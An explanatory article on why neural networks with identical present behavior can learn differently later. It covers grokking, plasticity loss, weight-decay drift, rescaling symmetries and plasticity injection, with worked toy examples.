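# Why neural networks that behave the same now can learn differently later: grokking, plasticity loss and the parameter measurements that predict them

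## What it means for two networks to behave the same now

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label, and the parameters determine which output each input produces. Training starts with random parameter values, feeds the network examples with known answers, and changes the values a little at a time to move the outputs toward those answers.

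Many different parameter settings produce the same outputs, so two networks can perform the same on any test they are given and still develop differently when training continues. Researchers study this because of two phenomena, grokking and plasticity loss. In grokking, a network that has memorized its training examples and fails on all others starts to generalize long after its training accuracy has stopped improving. In plasticity loss, a network that does well on its present task has become worse at learning the next one. In both cases, present performance is a poor predictor of later performance, and researchers have looked for parameter measurements that predict it better.

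### How training changes a network

The loss is a single number that grows with the network's errors on a set of examples. Its gradient lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, over and over:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the parameters after $t$ steps, $g$ is the gradient, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step takes little computation but is slightly noisy.

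Researchers train a network on some of the examples, the training data, and test it on the rest, the test data. They test on separate examples because a large network can reach 100 percent accuracy on its training data by storing each answer individually. Parameters that do this are called a memorizing solution. A generalizing solution fits the same training examples with a rule that also works on unseen ones.

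Weight decay adds a second pull on the parameters: at every step it shrinks each of them slightly toward zero. Their overall size is the weight norm $\lVert\theta\rVert$, the square root of the sum of their squares. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write weight decay as a penalty inside the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{fit}}(\theta) + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

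The constant $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty's gradient is $\alpha\theta$, so each step of plain gradient descent multiplies every parameter by $1-\eta\alpha$ in addition to correcting errors. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that adding the penalty is equivalent to shrinking the parameters directly for stochastic gradient descent, but not for Adam, an optimizer that scales the step for each parameter separately. Their variant, AdamW, applies the shrinking separately from this scaling. With either method, the shrinking continues after the network fits its data, so a network with no errors left to correct can still change.

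### Three grades of sameness

In the strictest sense, two networks behave the same if they give the same output on every possible input. For example, a toy network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and output $a \cdot b \cdot x$ computes the same function with $a=1, b=1$ as with $a=4, b=0.25$. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025), a study of deep linear networks, notes that modern networks have so many spare parameters that many settings give the same input-output behavior. No test of outputs can tell such networks apart, but further training can. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) built two small recurrent networks with identical outputs that diverged as soon as training began.

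A weaker requirement is the same output on the training data alone. The parameter settings that fit the training data exactly form the zero-loss set, and two members of it can disagree on every unseen example. This is the sense of sameness that applies to grokking. Varma and colleagues describe a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit (a circuit is, loosely, an internal mechanism that produces the outputs) that both get the training examples right but differ on the test set. In their simplified model, the memorizing circuit is a lookup table with correct entries for the training inputs and confident wrong ones for the test inputs. The two circuits give the same answers on the training data, but the confidence of those answers can differ.

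In the loosest sense, two networks behave the same if they get the same score, even if they make different mistakes. For example, both might classify 88 percent of a test set correctly but get different pictures wrong. Most work on plasticity loss uses this sense, typically comparing checkpoints (saved copies of a network's parameters at one moment of training) or comparing a long-trained network with a fresh one. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) plots checkpoints by how useful their features are on the current task and how quickly they adapt to a changed one, and concludes that the usefulness of the features does not necessarily determine the speed of adaptation.

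How closely two networks match limits what an experiment on them can prove. Two networks with equal scores may learn at different speeds simply because they compute different functions, which a more thorough test of their outputs might have revealed beforehand. If their outputs are identical on every input, any difference in learning speed must come from something that no test of outputs could detect.

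### What fixes the next training step

The update rule above depends on the parameters and the gradient, and the gradient depends on both the parameters and the data. The outputs affect the update only through the error. In the toy network, if a new example says that the input 1 should give 2, both settings are wrong by the same amount, because both currently give 1. With a squared-error loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-2)^2$, the gradient is $-b$ for $a$ and $-a$ for $b$. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 takes the first network to $1.01 \times 1.01$, an output of about 1.02, and the second to $4.0025 \times 0.29$, about 1.16. The second network's output moves about eight times as far as the first's, even though both networks started with the same behavior and were trained on the same example at the same learning rate.

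The settings of the training procedure matter too, chiefly the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. So does the effective learning rate, which is the size of a step relative to the size of the weights. The optimizer's memory also matters. The optimizer Adam, for example, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set each step. Two copies of a network with identical parameters will take different steps if these averages differ. Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, the official guide for the software library PyTorch, tells users who want to resume training to save the optimizer's state along with the parameters, and warns that the resulting file is often two to three times the size of the model alone.

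Adam's running averages can destabilize training when they are out of date. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) describes a network that is trained on random labels for a set of inputs, then trained further on new random labels. With Adam's default settings, training soon diverges. Gradients are small once the network has fitted the old labels, and they jump when the labels change. The average of the gradients catches up faster than the average of their squares, so for a while Adam divides a large number by a much smaller one and takes huge steps. Updating the averages faster and making them more robust to small gradients eases the problem. *SingularClip* (2026) lists out-of-date optimizer statistics as a recognized mechanism of plasticity loss and periodic partial resets as one remedy.

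Wang (2026), in *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics*, gives a fuller list of what can alter the next stretch of training. Besides parameters and optimizer averages, it includes step counters, the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data, random number streams and numerical precision. Wang also proves that two networks that agree on the immediate step may differ later. Adam's step depends on a ratio computed from two averages, so different pairs of averages can give the same ratio now but different ratios after new gradients update them. In Wang's experiments with the language model Mistral-7B, whether such a hidden difference showed up depended on which data came next.

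### Grokking: the original finding

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to fill in arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where $x/y$ means the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$, counting only remainders after division by 97. For instance, one divided by two is 49, because $2 \times 49 = 98$, which leaves remainder 1. They trained the network, which had about 400,000 parameters apart from its symbol embeddings, on a random half of the table's 9,312 entries. The inputs represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

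Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely changed until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. Test loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000 before it began to fall, so someone watching the usual measures of progress would have had good reason to stop training.

The delay depends heavily on how much data the network sees. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 percent of the entries available for training, removing one more percent of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise nearly together. On some tables, such as the one for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks memorized up to 95 percent of the entries but did not generalize within the training budget. A network with perfect training accuracy therefore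 may or may not generalize later.

Weight decay helped more than any other intervention Power and colleagues tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. They left it out of their famous million-step run to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Weight decay therefore speeds up grokking but isn't necessary for it.

These are tiny networks that see the same few thousand examples again and again. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that a large language model learns different training data at different times, with no single moment when it switches from memorizing to generalizing. The switch is local instead, and performance on a group of related test questions jumps some time after the loss on the matching training data has leveled off.

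### Plasticity loss: 2,000 tasks in a row

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave the standard demonstration of plasticity loss in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, into a long series of two-class tasks, such as telling cats from houses or stop signs from school buses. Each task used a random pair of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The network trained on 1,200 images for 250 passes and was then tested on 200 others, keeping its weights from one task to the next. The tasks do not get harder on average, so a falling test score means the network is learning less well.

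Early in the series of tasks, networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy. By the 2,000th task, they had fallen to about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only compute weighted sums of the pixels, and some ended below it. The preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), reports a drop from 89 to 77 percent. The architecture, optimizer and learning rate affected when the decline began, but it was severe across a wide range of choices. The main exceptions were methods that keep the weights small or repeatedly add randomness to them.

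At every change of task, the experimenters set the weights leading into the two output units to zero, so the network's answer could not depend on the picture. It therefore started task 2,000 at 50 percent, just as it had started task 2. Whatever made the later task go worse was in the inner layers, where, among other changes, many units had gone dormant, with average activations close to zero.

This setting is harsh because each task replaces the last without warning. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each task into the next by mixing their inputs, labels or samples, and found that much of the plasticity loss disappeared. The ImageNet figures are best read as showing the effects of abrupt change, and they probably overstate the problem for data that drift slowly.

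### Fitting, generalizing and remembering

"Plasticity" covers two abilities that can fail separately. One is trainability, the ability to reduce the training loss on a new task. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, measure it as the share of the loss on a new task that $k$ further steps of training can be expected to remove:

$$G^{(k)}(\theta) = \frac{L(\theta) - \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_k)]}{L(\theta)}$$

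A network whose loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 has a gain of 0.75, which is the drop in loss divided by the starting loss. Dividing by the starting loss avoids penalizing a network that starts with a low loss and has little room to improve in absolute terms. Other researchers measure learning speed, accuracy after a fixed amount of training, or the gap to a freshly initialized network, so different papers may rank the same networks differently by plasticity.

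The other ability is generalizing on the new task, which can suffer while trainability is intact. Liu and Mou cite Ash and Adams's finding that networks given a warm start, meaning that training continued from already trained parameters instead of random ones, converged faster but generalized worse. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, reserve the name "primacy bias" for this kind of harm from early data. They use "loss of plasticity" for a declining ability to reduce the training loss, but also more broadly. According to *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), generalization depends on trainability more than the reverse. A network whose updates have stopped working cannot learn anything that would carry over to unseen data, but a network can keep updating without its gains carrying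 over. The ImageNet result above is a test score, so by itself it does not show which ability failed.

Forgetting is a separate problem from plasticity loss. A network could forget its old tasks completely and still learn new ones as quickly as it did at the start. Dohare and colleagues separated the two problems in a second experiment, on the image collection CIFAR-100. They added five classes at a time up to 100 and kept training on all the old classes, which left little room for forgetting. At each stage they compared the network with one retrained from scratch on the same classes. The continuing network was ahead at first, fell behind after 40 classes, and finished 5 percent lower in accuracy. Forgetting and plasticity loss together do not explain everything that goes wrong when data arrive in sequence. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) limited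 forgetting and controlled for plasticity, but networks that saw all their data together still generalized better than networks that saw it in separate chunks.

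## Networks with identical outputs that learn differently

### Two weights, one function

In the toy network with output $f(x) = abx$, more unequal weights make the difference in learning much larger. A copy with $a=1, b=1$ and a copy with $a=10, b=0.1$ still compute the same function.

We now train both networks on the same new example as before, in which the input 1 should give 2, with the same squared-error loss. Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight. In the second network, the large weight therefore barely changes, while the small weight's update is a hundred times as big. At a learning rate of 0.01, the small weight doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 in one step, which brings the output to the target.

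| Weights | Output before | After one step at 0.01 | After one step at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 2.00 | 11.0 |

At the lower rate, the first network takes more than 70 steps to get past 1.9. At the higher rate it takes seven, but the second network overshoots to 11.0, swings to about −71 on the next step and diverges. Which network learns better therefore depends on the learning rate.

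To see where the difference comes from, write $e = 2 - ab$ for the shortfall and multiply the two updated weights together:

$$(a+\eta e b)(b+\eta e a) = ab + \eta e\,(a^2+b^2) + \eta^2 e^2\, ab$$

The last term is tiny when the learning rate $\eta$ is small, so the output changes at a speed proportional to the error times $a^2+b^2$. That sum is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second, so the second learns about 50 times as fast. The outputs depend only on the product $ab$, and when that product is 1, the sum can be any number from 2 upward. The sum is also the square of the weight norm, so measuring the parameters predicts the learning speed exactly in this model, though large networks don't follow such a simple rule.

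The difference also outlasts the training. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a version of this model with many inputs. When both layers share one learning rate and the steps are very small, the squared output weight minus the squared length of the input weights stays constant. In the two-weight case, $a^2-b^2$ stays at 0 for one network and 99.99 for the other. After learning the new example, the first has weights near 1.41 and 1.41, the second near 10 and 0.2. They agree on every input again, and the second would still respond about 25 times as fast to the next example. (Weight decay does gradually shrink the gap.)

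### Rescaling in larger networks

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on their weighted input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged, just as in the toy model. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogs many such transformations, including one in the attention layers of transformers. Not all of them affect learning. For example, swapping two units along with all their weights reorders the parameters, but gradient descent treats the units alike, so training proceeds as before with the two units swapped.

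A ReLU unit with several inputs has both a strength and a direction, which is the pattern of inputs it responds to. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) derives a separate speed for each. If $a$ is the output weight and $r$ is the length of the incoming weight vector, the strength changes at a rate proportional to $a^2+r^2$, as in the toy model, but the direction turns at a rate proportional to $a/r$. A unit with $a=10, r=0.1$ and one with $a=0.1, r=10$ therefore adjust their strength equally fast, but the first turns 10,000 times as fast. Turning changes what the network represents internally, which is called feature learning, so the weight norm alone does not determine how a unit will learn.

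Wang then trained eight units that all began with the same direction and an equal share of the output. When their weights were scaled alike, the eight learned the target together and kept equal shares. When one unit had the larger output weight and the other seven had the larger input weights, that unit took over and the others' contributions faded to zero. Both networks began with the same outputs and converged to the same function, so comparing outputs at the beginning or end would not have revealed the difference. Wang proves this for an idealized problem with normally distributed inputs and one feature to learn. With two features and units that differed at the start, changing only the scales still changed which units learned which feature.

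Scale can also affect grokking. Kunin and colleagues found that networks grokked modular arithmetic sooner when their starting weights let the early layers learn faster.

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, trained image classifiers with two hidden layers of 4,000 units each. They made an unbalanced twin of each network by picking 2,000 units at random and rescaling each by ten times a random number, which left the network's function unchanged. Stochastic gradient descent did far worse on the twins, and in many cases their errors were too high to fit on the published charts. The paper also introduces an optimizer, Path-SGD, that adjusts each weight's step for the size of the other weights along the same paths through the network. With this optimizer, the original and its twin produced identical learning curves. The twins' poor performance under stochastic gradient descent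 therefore came from the combination of their weights and the training rule.

Those rescalings were deliberately extreme. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, looked for helpful ones and applied them once, before training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the rescaled networks reached 99 percent training accuracy up to 1.5 times as fast. The speedup was largest in a network with three hidden layers and shrank in deeper networks and at higher learning rates. Networks with standard random weights apparently train somewhat slower than they could, but the difference is much smaller than the one Neyshabur and colleagues produced.

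### Plasticity injection

Rescaling experiments mostly use networks that have not trained yet. For studying plasticity loss, it is more useful to compare a long-trained network with one that behaves identically but has fresh weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build the second network from the first.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. When an agent's score stops rising, its network may have lost plasticity, or the agent may never have tried the actions that would earn more. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the network's outputs determine the agent's actions, and so the data it learns from. Resetting some of the network's weights doesn't show which explanation is right, because the reset also changes the outputs, so the agent acts differently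 and sees different data.

Plasticity injection leaves the outputs alone. It treats the first layers of the network as an encoder, which turns the input $x$ into features $z$, and the remaining layers as a head $h_\theta$, which turns the features into outputs. At a chosen moment, the experimenters:

1. freeze the old head's weights $\theta$;
2. add a new head of the same shape with random weights $\theta'_1$, which training will change;
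3. add an exact duplicate of the new head, with weights $\theta'_2$, and freeze it;
4. compute the output from all three heads as

$$h_{\theta}(z) + h_{\theta'_1}(z) - h_{\theta'_2}(z)$$

Suppose the old head gives 3.0 for some input and the new head initially gives 0.4. The output is $3.0 + 0.4 - 0.4 = 3.0$, as before. If training later moves the new head to 0.9, the output becomes $3.0 + 0.9 - 0.4 = 3.5$. The new head learns a correction to the old one, starting from zero.

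The number of trainable weights stays the same, since one head freezes as another of equal size begins to learn. The encoder keeps learning, and its first update is the same as it would have been without the injection, because the new head and its duplicate also cancel in the encoder's gradient. At that moment, the injection changes only how the head will learn.

### Results on 57 Atari games

Nikishin and colleagues tested this on Double DQN, an agent whose network estimates how much reward each action will bring. The agent played 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each, with three random seeds per game. The head was the last two of the network's five layers. Most experiments used a single injection at 50 million frames, but the team also tried 25 and 100 million.

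The aggregate score was 20 percent higher with injection than with the other remedies the team tried in mid-training: resetting the last layers, shrinking all the weights and adding noise, or widening the last layers. None of these other remedies did significantly better than no intervention. The effect of injection varied widely between games. Judging the learning curves by eye, the team counted 12 games with a consistent improvement, 18 with a minor one, 24 with a negligible effect and 3 with a negative one.

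Injection helped most clearly in Phoenix, where the ordinary agent's score had stopped rising and injection doubled the final returns. Earlier injections helped sooner, which suggests that plasticity loss became a problem around 25 million frames. In Space Invaders, the ordinary agent kept improving, but the injected agent improved faster toward the end. Injection timing made no difference there, so the team inferred that lack of plasticity did not limit the agent until about 100 million frames.

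In Assault the agent was also stuck, at a score of around 2,800, but injection did not help. The team watched a video of a skilled player and saw that at about that score enemies begin to arrive from the left and right. Until then they come only from above, so the agent has learned that shooting sideways is useless. The team concluded that the obstacle was exploration, which is plausible given the footage, but they did not report an experiment to confirm it. In Robotank, injection brought no gain because the ordinary agent was already learning steadily.

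Each game had only three runs, so small differences in a single game are weak evidence, but the doubled score in Phoenix is harder to attribute to chance. The two versions of the Phoenix agent gave the same outputs at the moment of injection and had the same number of trainable weights, so their outputs at that point did not determine how much the agent could still learn.

### Was it plasticity?

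The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a substantial improvement after injection as confirmation that plasticity loss had been limiting the agent's performance. Nikishin and colleagues more cautiously call this explanation "our best interpretation".

The main reason for caution is that the injected network is bigger. Its two frozen heads still contribute to the output, and an old head plus a trained correction may represent functions that no single head of that size could. Some of the team's results fit this explanation. A network with the same total number of weights, trained from the beginning, scored about as well as the injected one. Repeated injections beat a single injection only when the network was small. The team attributes this to larger networks keeping their plasticity longer, but a lack of capacity in small networks would produce the same pattern.

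Other evidence also suggests that size is not the whole explanation. Widening the last layers in mid-training enlarged the network too, and even added trainable weights, but brought no significant gain. However, it disturbed the outputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The formula also weakens the objection, because the ordinary agent and the injected one can be seen as the same three-headed network with different starting values. If the new head and its duplicate started from the old head's trained weights instead of random ones, the two frozen heads would always cancel and leave $h_{\theta'_1}$, which is just the original network.

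The team largely ruled out the optimizer's running statistics as the cause of the benefit. Clearing them for the last two layers, without adding new weights, had little effect, and giving the new head the old head's statistics did not remove the benefit. The gains grew with the learning rate and the number of updates per frame, both of which earlier work had linked to plasticity loss.

Later tests by other groups gave mixed results. Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, used injection to find which part of an agent was failing. Each agent controlled a simulated body from camera images, using one module (the actor) to choose actions and another (the critic) to estimate their value. When agents trained without data augmentation (slight alterations to the images) for the first million steps, injecting the critic markedly improved performance.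 When they trained with augmentation from the start, injecting either module had no effect.

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had less success using injection with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the agent's current experience. In a simple maze game, injection did worse than no intervention under all three kinds of change they tested. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports little effect from injections made 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way through training.

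Both of these studies injected only the final layer or layers, and that may matter a great deal. Suppose the head is a single linear layer with weight matrix $W$, as output layers usually are. The injected output is then

$$Wz + W'_1 z - W'_2 z = (W + W'_1 - W'_2)\,z$$

The gradient for $W'_1$ is the error times the features $z$, the same as for $W$. Under plain gradient descent, the injected network therefore learns just as the old one would have, whatever the new layer's random starting weights. Nikishin and colleagues replaced two layers that had a nonlinear step between them, so the starting weights did affect the gradient. The algebra would explain finding no effect from injection, but not the harm that Juliani and Ash saw. Juliani and Ash describe blocking the gradient in the original layer and the duplicate, whereas Nikishin and colleagues let it pass through the frozen heads to the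 encoder. This difference could partly explain the harm.

Even where injection works, it does not show what the old head had lost, because a fresh head differs from a trained one in many ways, including the size of its weights, the number of units that still respond and the curvature of the loss. Nikishin and colleagues list which property matters as an open question, and *AltNet* (2025) still describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown.

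They did test one candidate, the weight norm, which had grown by very different amounts in different games. Penalizing large weights barely changed the aggregate score, and stronger penalties made it much worse. This puzzled them, and they suggested that the penalty might push weights toward zero before the agent has found any rewards. In Juliani and Ash's experiments, the same kind of penalty did reduce plasticity loss.

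## How weight decay keeps changing a network that already fits its data

Weight decay keeps shrinking a network's parameters after the network has fitted its training data. When this introduces error on the training data, the loss gradient corrects it. The network therefore moves along the zero-loss set, which contains all the parameter settings that fit the data, and its predictions on unseen inputs can change as it moves.

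### An example with two weights

Suppose a model computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, the input (1, 0) with target 1. Fitting this example requires $w_1 = 1$ but leaves $w_2$ free, because $x_2$ is zero. On the test input (0, 1), the target is 0 and the model's output is $w_2$.

The starting weights (1, 5) and (1, 0) both fit the training example. On the test input, (1, 5) gives 5, while (1, 0) gives the correct answer, 0. In this toy problem, (1, 5) is a memorizing solution and (1, 0) is a generalizing one.

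We now train with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ and the loss $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$. The mathematics is simplest for gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, where time stands for the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = (1-w_1) - \lambda w_1, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = -\lambda w_2$$

The data hold $w_1$ in place, at $1/(1+\lambda)$. Nothing holds $w_2$, which decays as $w_2(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a start at (1, 5), the model develops as follows:

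| Time | Training output, $w_1$ (target 1) | Test output, $w_2$ (target 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 4.76 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.84 |
| 230 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 460 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, 460 time units is about 4,600 steps. The test error almost disappears while the training output changes by 1 percent. A model that starts at (1, 0) stays there, apart from the same 1 percent change.

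Starting the weights at (3, 5) instead produces the familiar grokking pattern. The first weight falls from 3 to about 1 within five time units, so the model soon fits its data, but the second still takes about 460 time units to fall from 5 to 0.05.

### Fast fitting, then slow drift

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that a much wider class of models goes through the same two phases when weight decay is weak. They study gradient flow on a training loss $L$:

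$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta) - \lambda\theta$$

In the fast phase, the weight decay term has little effect. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the parameters' path over any fixed length of time approaches the path they would follow without weight decay, which in the cases of interest here leads to the zero-loss set.

The slow phase becomes visible when time is measured in units of $1/\lambda$. With $\tau = \lambda t$, the equation becomes

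$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tau} = -\theta - \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla L(\theta)$$

When $\lambda$ is small, the gradient term is enormous anywhere away from the zero-loss set, so it cancels any movement off the set almost at once. Only the part of the shrinking that points along the set remains:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tau} = -P(\theta)\,\theta$$

Here $P(\theta)$ is the projection onto the directions in which the loss has no curvature, which are the directions in which the network can move without losing its fit. They form the null space of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In the two-weight example, the only such direction is along $w_2$. The projection turns (1, 5) into (0, 5), so weight decay acts only on $w_2$. In most networks the zero-loss set is curved, and $P$ changes from point to point.

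The fast initial fitting lasts for a time of order $\ln(1/\lambda)$, and the slow drift that follows takes a time of order $1/\lambda$. Reducing $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the first from about 5 to about 9 and the second from about 100 to about 10,000, so weaker weight decay lengthens the plateau much more than the initial fitting.

Weakening weight decay delays the change it causes but doesn't make that change smaller. In the two-weight example, if we fix a time and let $\lambda$ go to zero, $w_2$ stays at 5 however late that time is, so the model ends at (1, 5). If we instead fix $\lambda$, let training time go to infinity and only then let $\lambda$ go to zero, the model ends at (1, 0). Boursier and colleagues identify grokking with this mismatch between the two limits.

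### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires that the loss is smooth and that the parameters stay bounded when the network is trained without weight decay. The points that training reaches must also form a smooth surface of local minima, and the loss must curve upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction that leaves the surface.

Networks with ReLU units don't satisfy the smoothness assumption, but they seem to behave the same way. Boursier and colleagues trained one with 100 hidden units on ten points from a simple bent curve. The training loss was close to zero by time 1, but the network's curve matched the original poorly between the points until the weights had shrunk. By about time 100,000, the network's curve had far fewer bends and generalized much better.

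The assumption that the zero-loss set is a smooth surface is harder to set aside. In another experiment, the team hid half the entries of a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3, meaning that it can be built from three patterns, and trained a model to fill them in. The model quickly fitted the visible entries using many more than three patterns. From around time 100, all but three of the patterns began to fade, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix. But the zero-loss set is not smooth at low-rank matrices, so the theorem describes the model's drift toward such a solution but not its arrival there.

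Even when every assumption holds, the drift may end at a local minimum of the weight norm within the set of weights that fit the data, and other weights in that set may have a smaller norm.

### A simulation with no training error

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) reached a very similar result in concurrent work. One example is a two-weight model trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. Its weights start at (−1, 1) and reach about (0, 2) in roughly ten steps. The model then gets that sum right but most others wrong. Over a few hundred more steps, the weights move to about (1, 1), where the model adds any two numbers correctly.

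Musat proves that a network trained with squared error and weak enough weight decay stays arbitrarily close to the zero-loss set, the weights that fit the training data exactly, if it starts there. He also proves that the loss gradient near this set is almost perpendicular to it, so the gradient keeps the network near the set but barely moves it along the set. Musat then trained small networks on modular addition and compared each update with an estimate of the direction that reduces the norm fastest while preserving the fit. The updates matched this direction most closely during the grokking stage.

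A second experiment kept training loss at exactly zero throughout. Musat simulated a two-layer network that adds numbers modulo 37. At every step, the simulation set the second layer to the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly, then moved the first layer in the direction that reduced the total weight norm. In five runs, test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000. The first layer came to arrange the numbers on circles, as happens in networks that grok modular addition in ordinary training.

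This is good evidence that reducing the norm is enough to produce both the delay and the new representation on this task, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, where the second layer doesn't adjust instantly.

Musat also proves that the zero-loss set has no irregular points for almost every choice of training targets. The difficulty with low-rank matrices can still arise when the targets follow a simple rule, because such targets are not chosen at random and can be among the exceptions.

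### Drift does not have to help

Boursier and colleagues point out that their theorem is about optimization and does not by itself imply better test performance. For example, if the correct answer for the test input (0, 1) were 5 instead of 0, the model that starts at (1, 5) would begin with a perfect test score and lose it through the same drift.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, deliberately produced this reversal and called it "misgrokking". They trained a simple network on 32 examples from two classes separated by a wide gap. Test accuracy reached 100 percent early, stayed there for a long time, and then fell to nearly 50 percent, no better than guessing. The network first found a solution that used many inputs a little, which suited these data, but later moved to one with smaller weights that relied on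 too few inputs.

Weight decay can also move the weights without changing test performance. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) divides the directions in weight space that preserve the training fit by whether they change predictions on new data. In the linear models Kim solves, only movement that changes these predictions contributes to the slow fall in test error.

In the network with output $abx$, weight decay can change the weights a lot while barely changing the predictions. Suppose the network has learned to output 1 for the input 1, with weights $a=10$ and $b=0.1$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, weight decay brings the two weights closer together, and $a^2+b^2$ falls from 100 to about 2.7 in 200 time units. The outputs stay within about 1 percent of their original values, but the network's learning speed, which is proportional to $a^2+b^2$, falls by a factor of about 37.

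The theorem also excludes most classification problems that a network can solve perfectly on its training data. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network assigns more probability to the right answer. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights reduce the loss further but never bring it to zero. Without weight decay the weights would grow forever, so the fast phase has no endpoint from which a drift could begin. Musat's results don't cover cross-entropy either.

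### From fixed features to learned ones

The drift equation says nothing about why the fast phase so often ends in a memorizing solution. The lazy-to-rich account offers an explanation. When the parameters have moved only a little from their starting values $\theta_0$, the network's output is approximately

$$f(\theta, x) \approx f(\theta_0, x) + \nabla f(\theta_0, x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The entries of $\nabla f(\theta_0,x)$ depend on the input and the random starting parameters, but not on anything the network has learned. They act as fixed features, and training only adjusts the weight on each one. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, the parameters move far enough to change the features.

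A large network has so many random features that it can usually fit its training data by reweighting them, even if they don't suit the task. In the lazy-to-rich account, a network groks when it first fits the data this way and only later learns features that generalize.

Lyu and colleagues worked out when the change comes for networks that start with large weights. Let $s$ be the factor by which the experimenter enlarges the starting weights. Weight decay shrinks them to about $s\,e^{-\lambda t}$ times their original values while their direction hardly changes. As long as that multiplier is large, a tiny turn in the weights has a big effect on the output, so the network can fit its data with almost unchanged features. The multiplier falls to 1 at

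$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\lambda}$$

Around that time, the network can no longer keep its fit without changing its features. The team proved that the transition is sharp. At 99 percent of this time, a network with a large enough $s$ still behaves like a model with fixed features. By 101 percent, it is close to a solution that, at least locally, has the smallest weights that fit the data or, in classification, the widest margin between classes for its weight norm. Unlike the drift theorem, the proof covers classification, but it requires very large starting weights and does not describe the path between the two solutions.

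One of their experiments shows how poor the early solution can be. They trained a model to fill in a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5 percent of its entries. According to the theory, the fixed-feature solution reproduces the given entries and puts zero in every other cell. The model minimized its training loss in about ten steps, but its test loss dropped only after about a million.

They saw the same pattern when they trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97. Larger starting weights delayed generalization, and stronger weight decay made it happen earlier, but training accuracy collapsed when the weight decay was too strong.

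Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, tested the idea by multiplying the network's output by a constant instead of changing the starting weights. A large constant makes training lazier, because small parameter changes then have large effects. A larger constant lengthened the delay, and a small one eliminated it both for images of handwritten digits and for a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Large starting weights therefore seem to matter in grokking mainly because they are one of several ways to make a network lazy.

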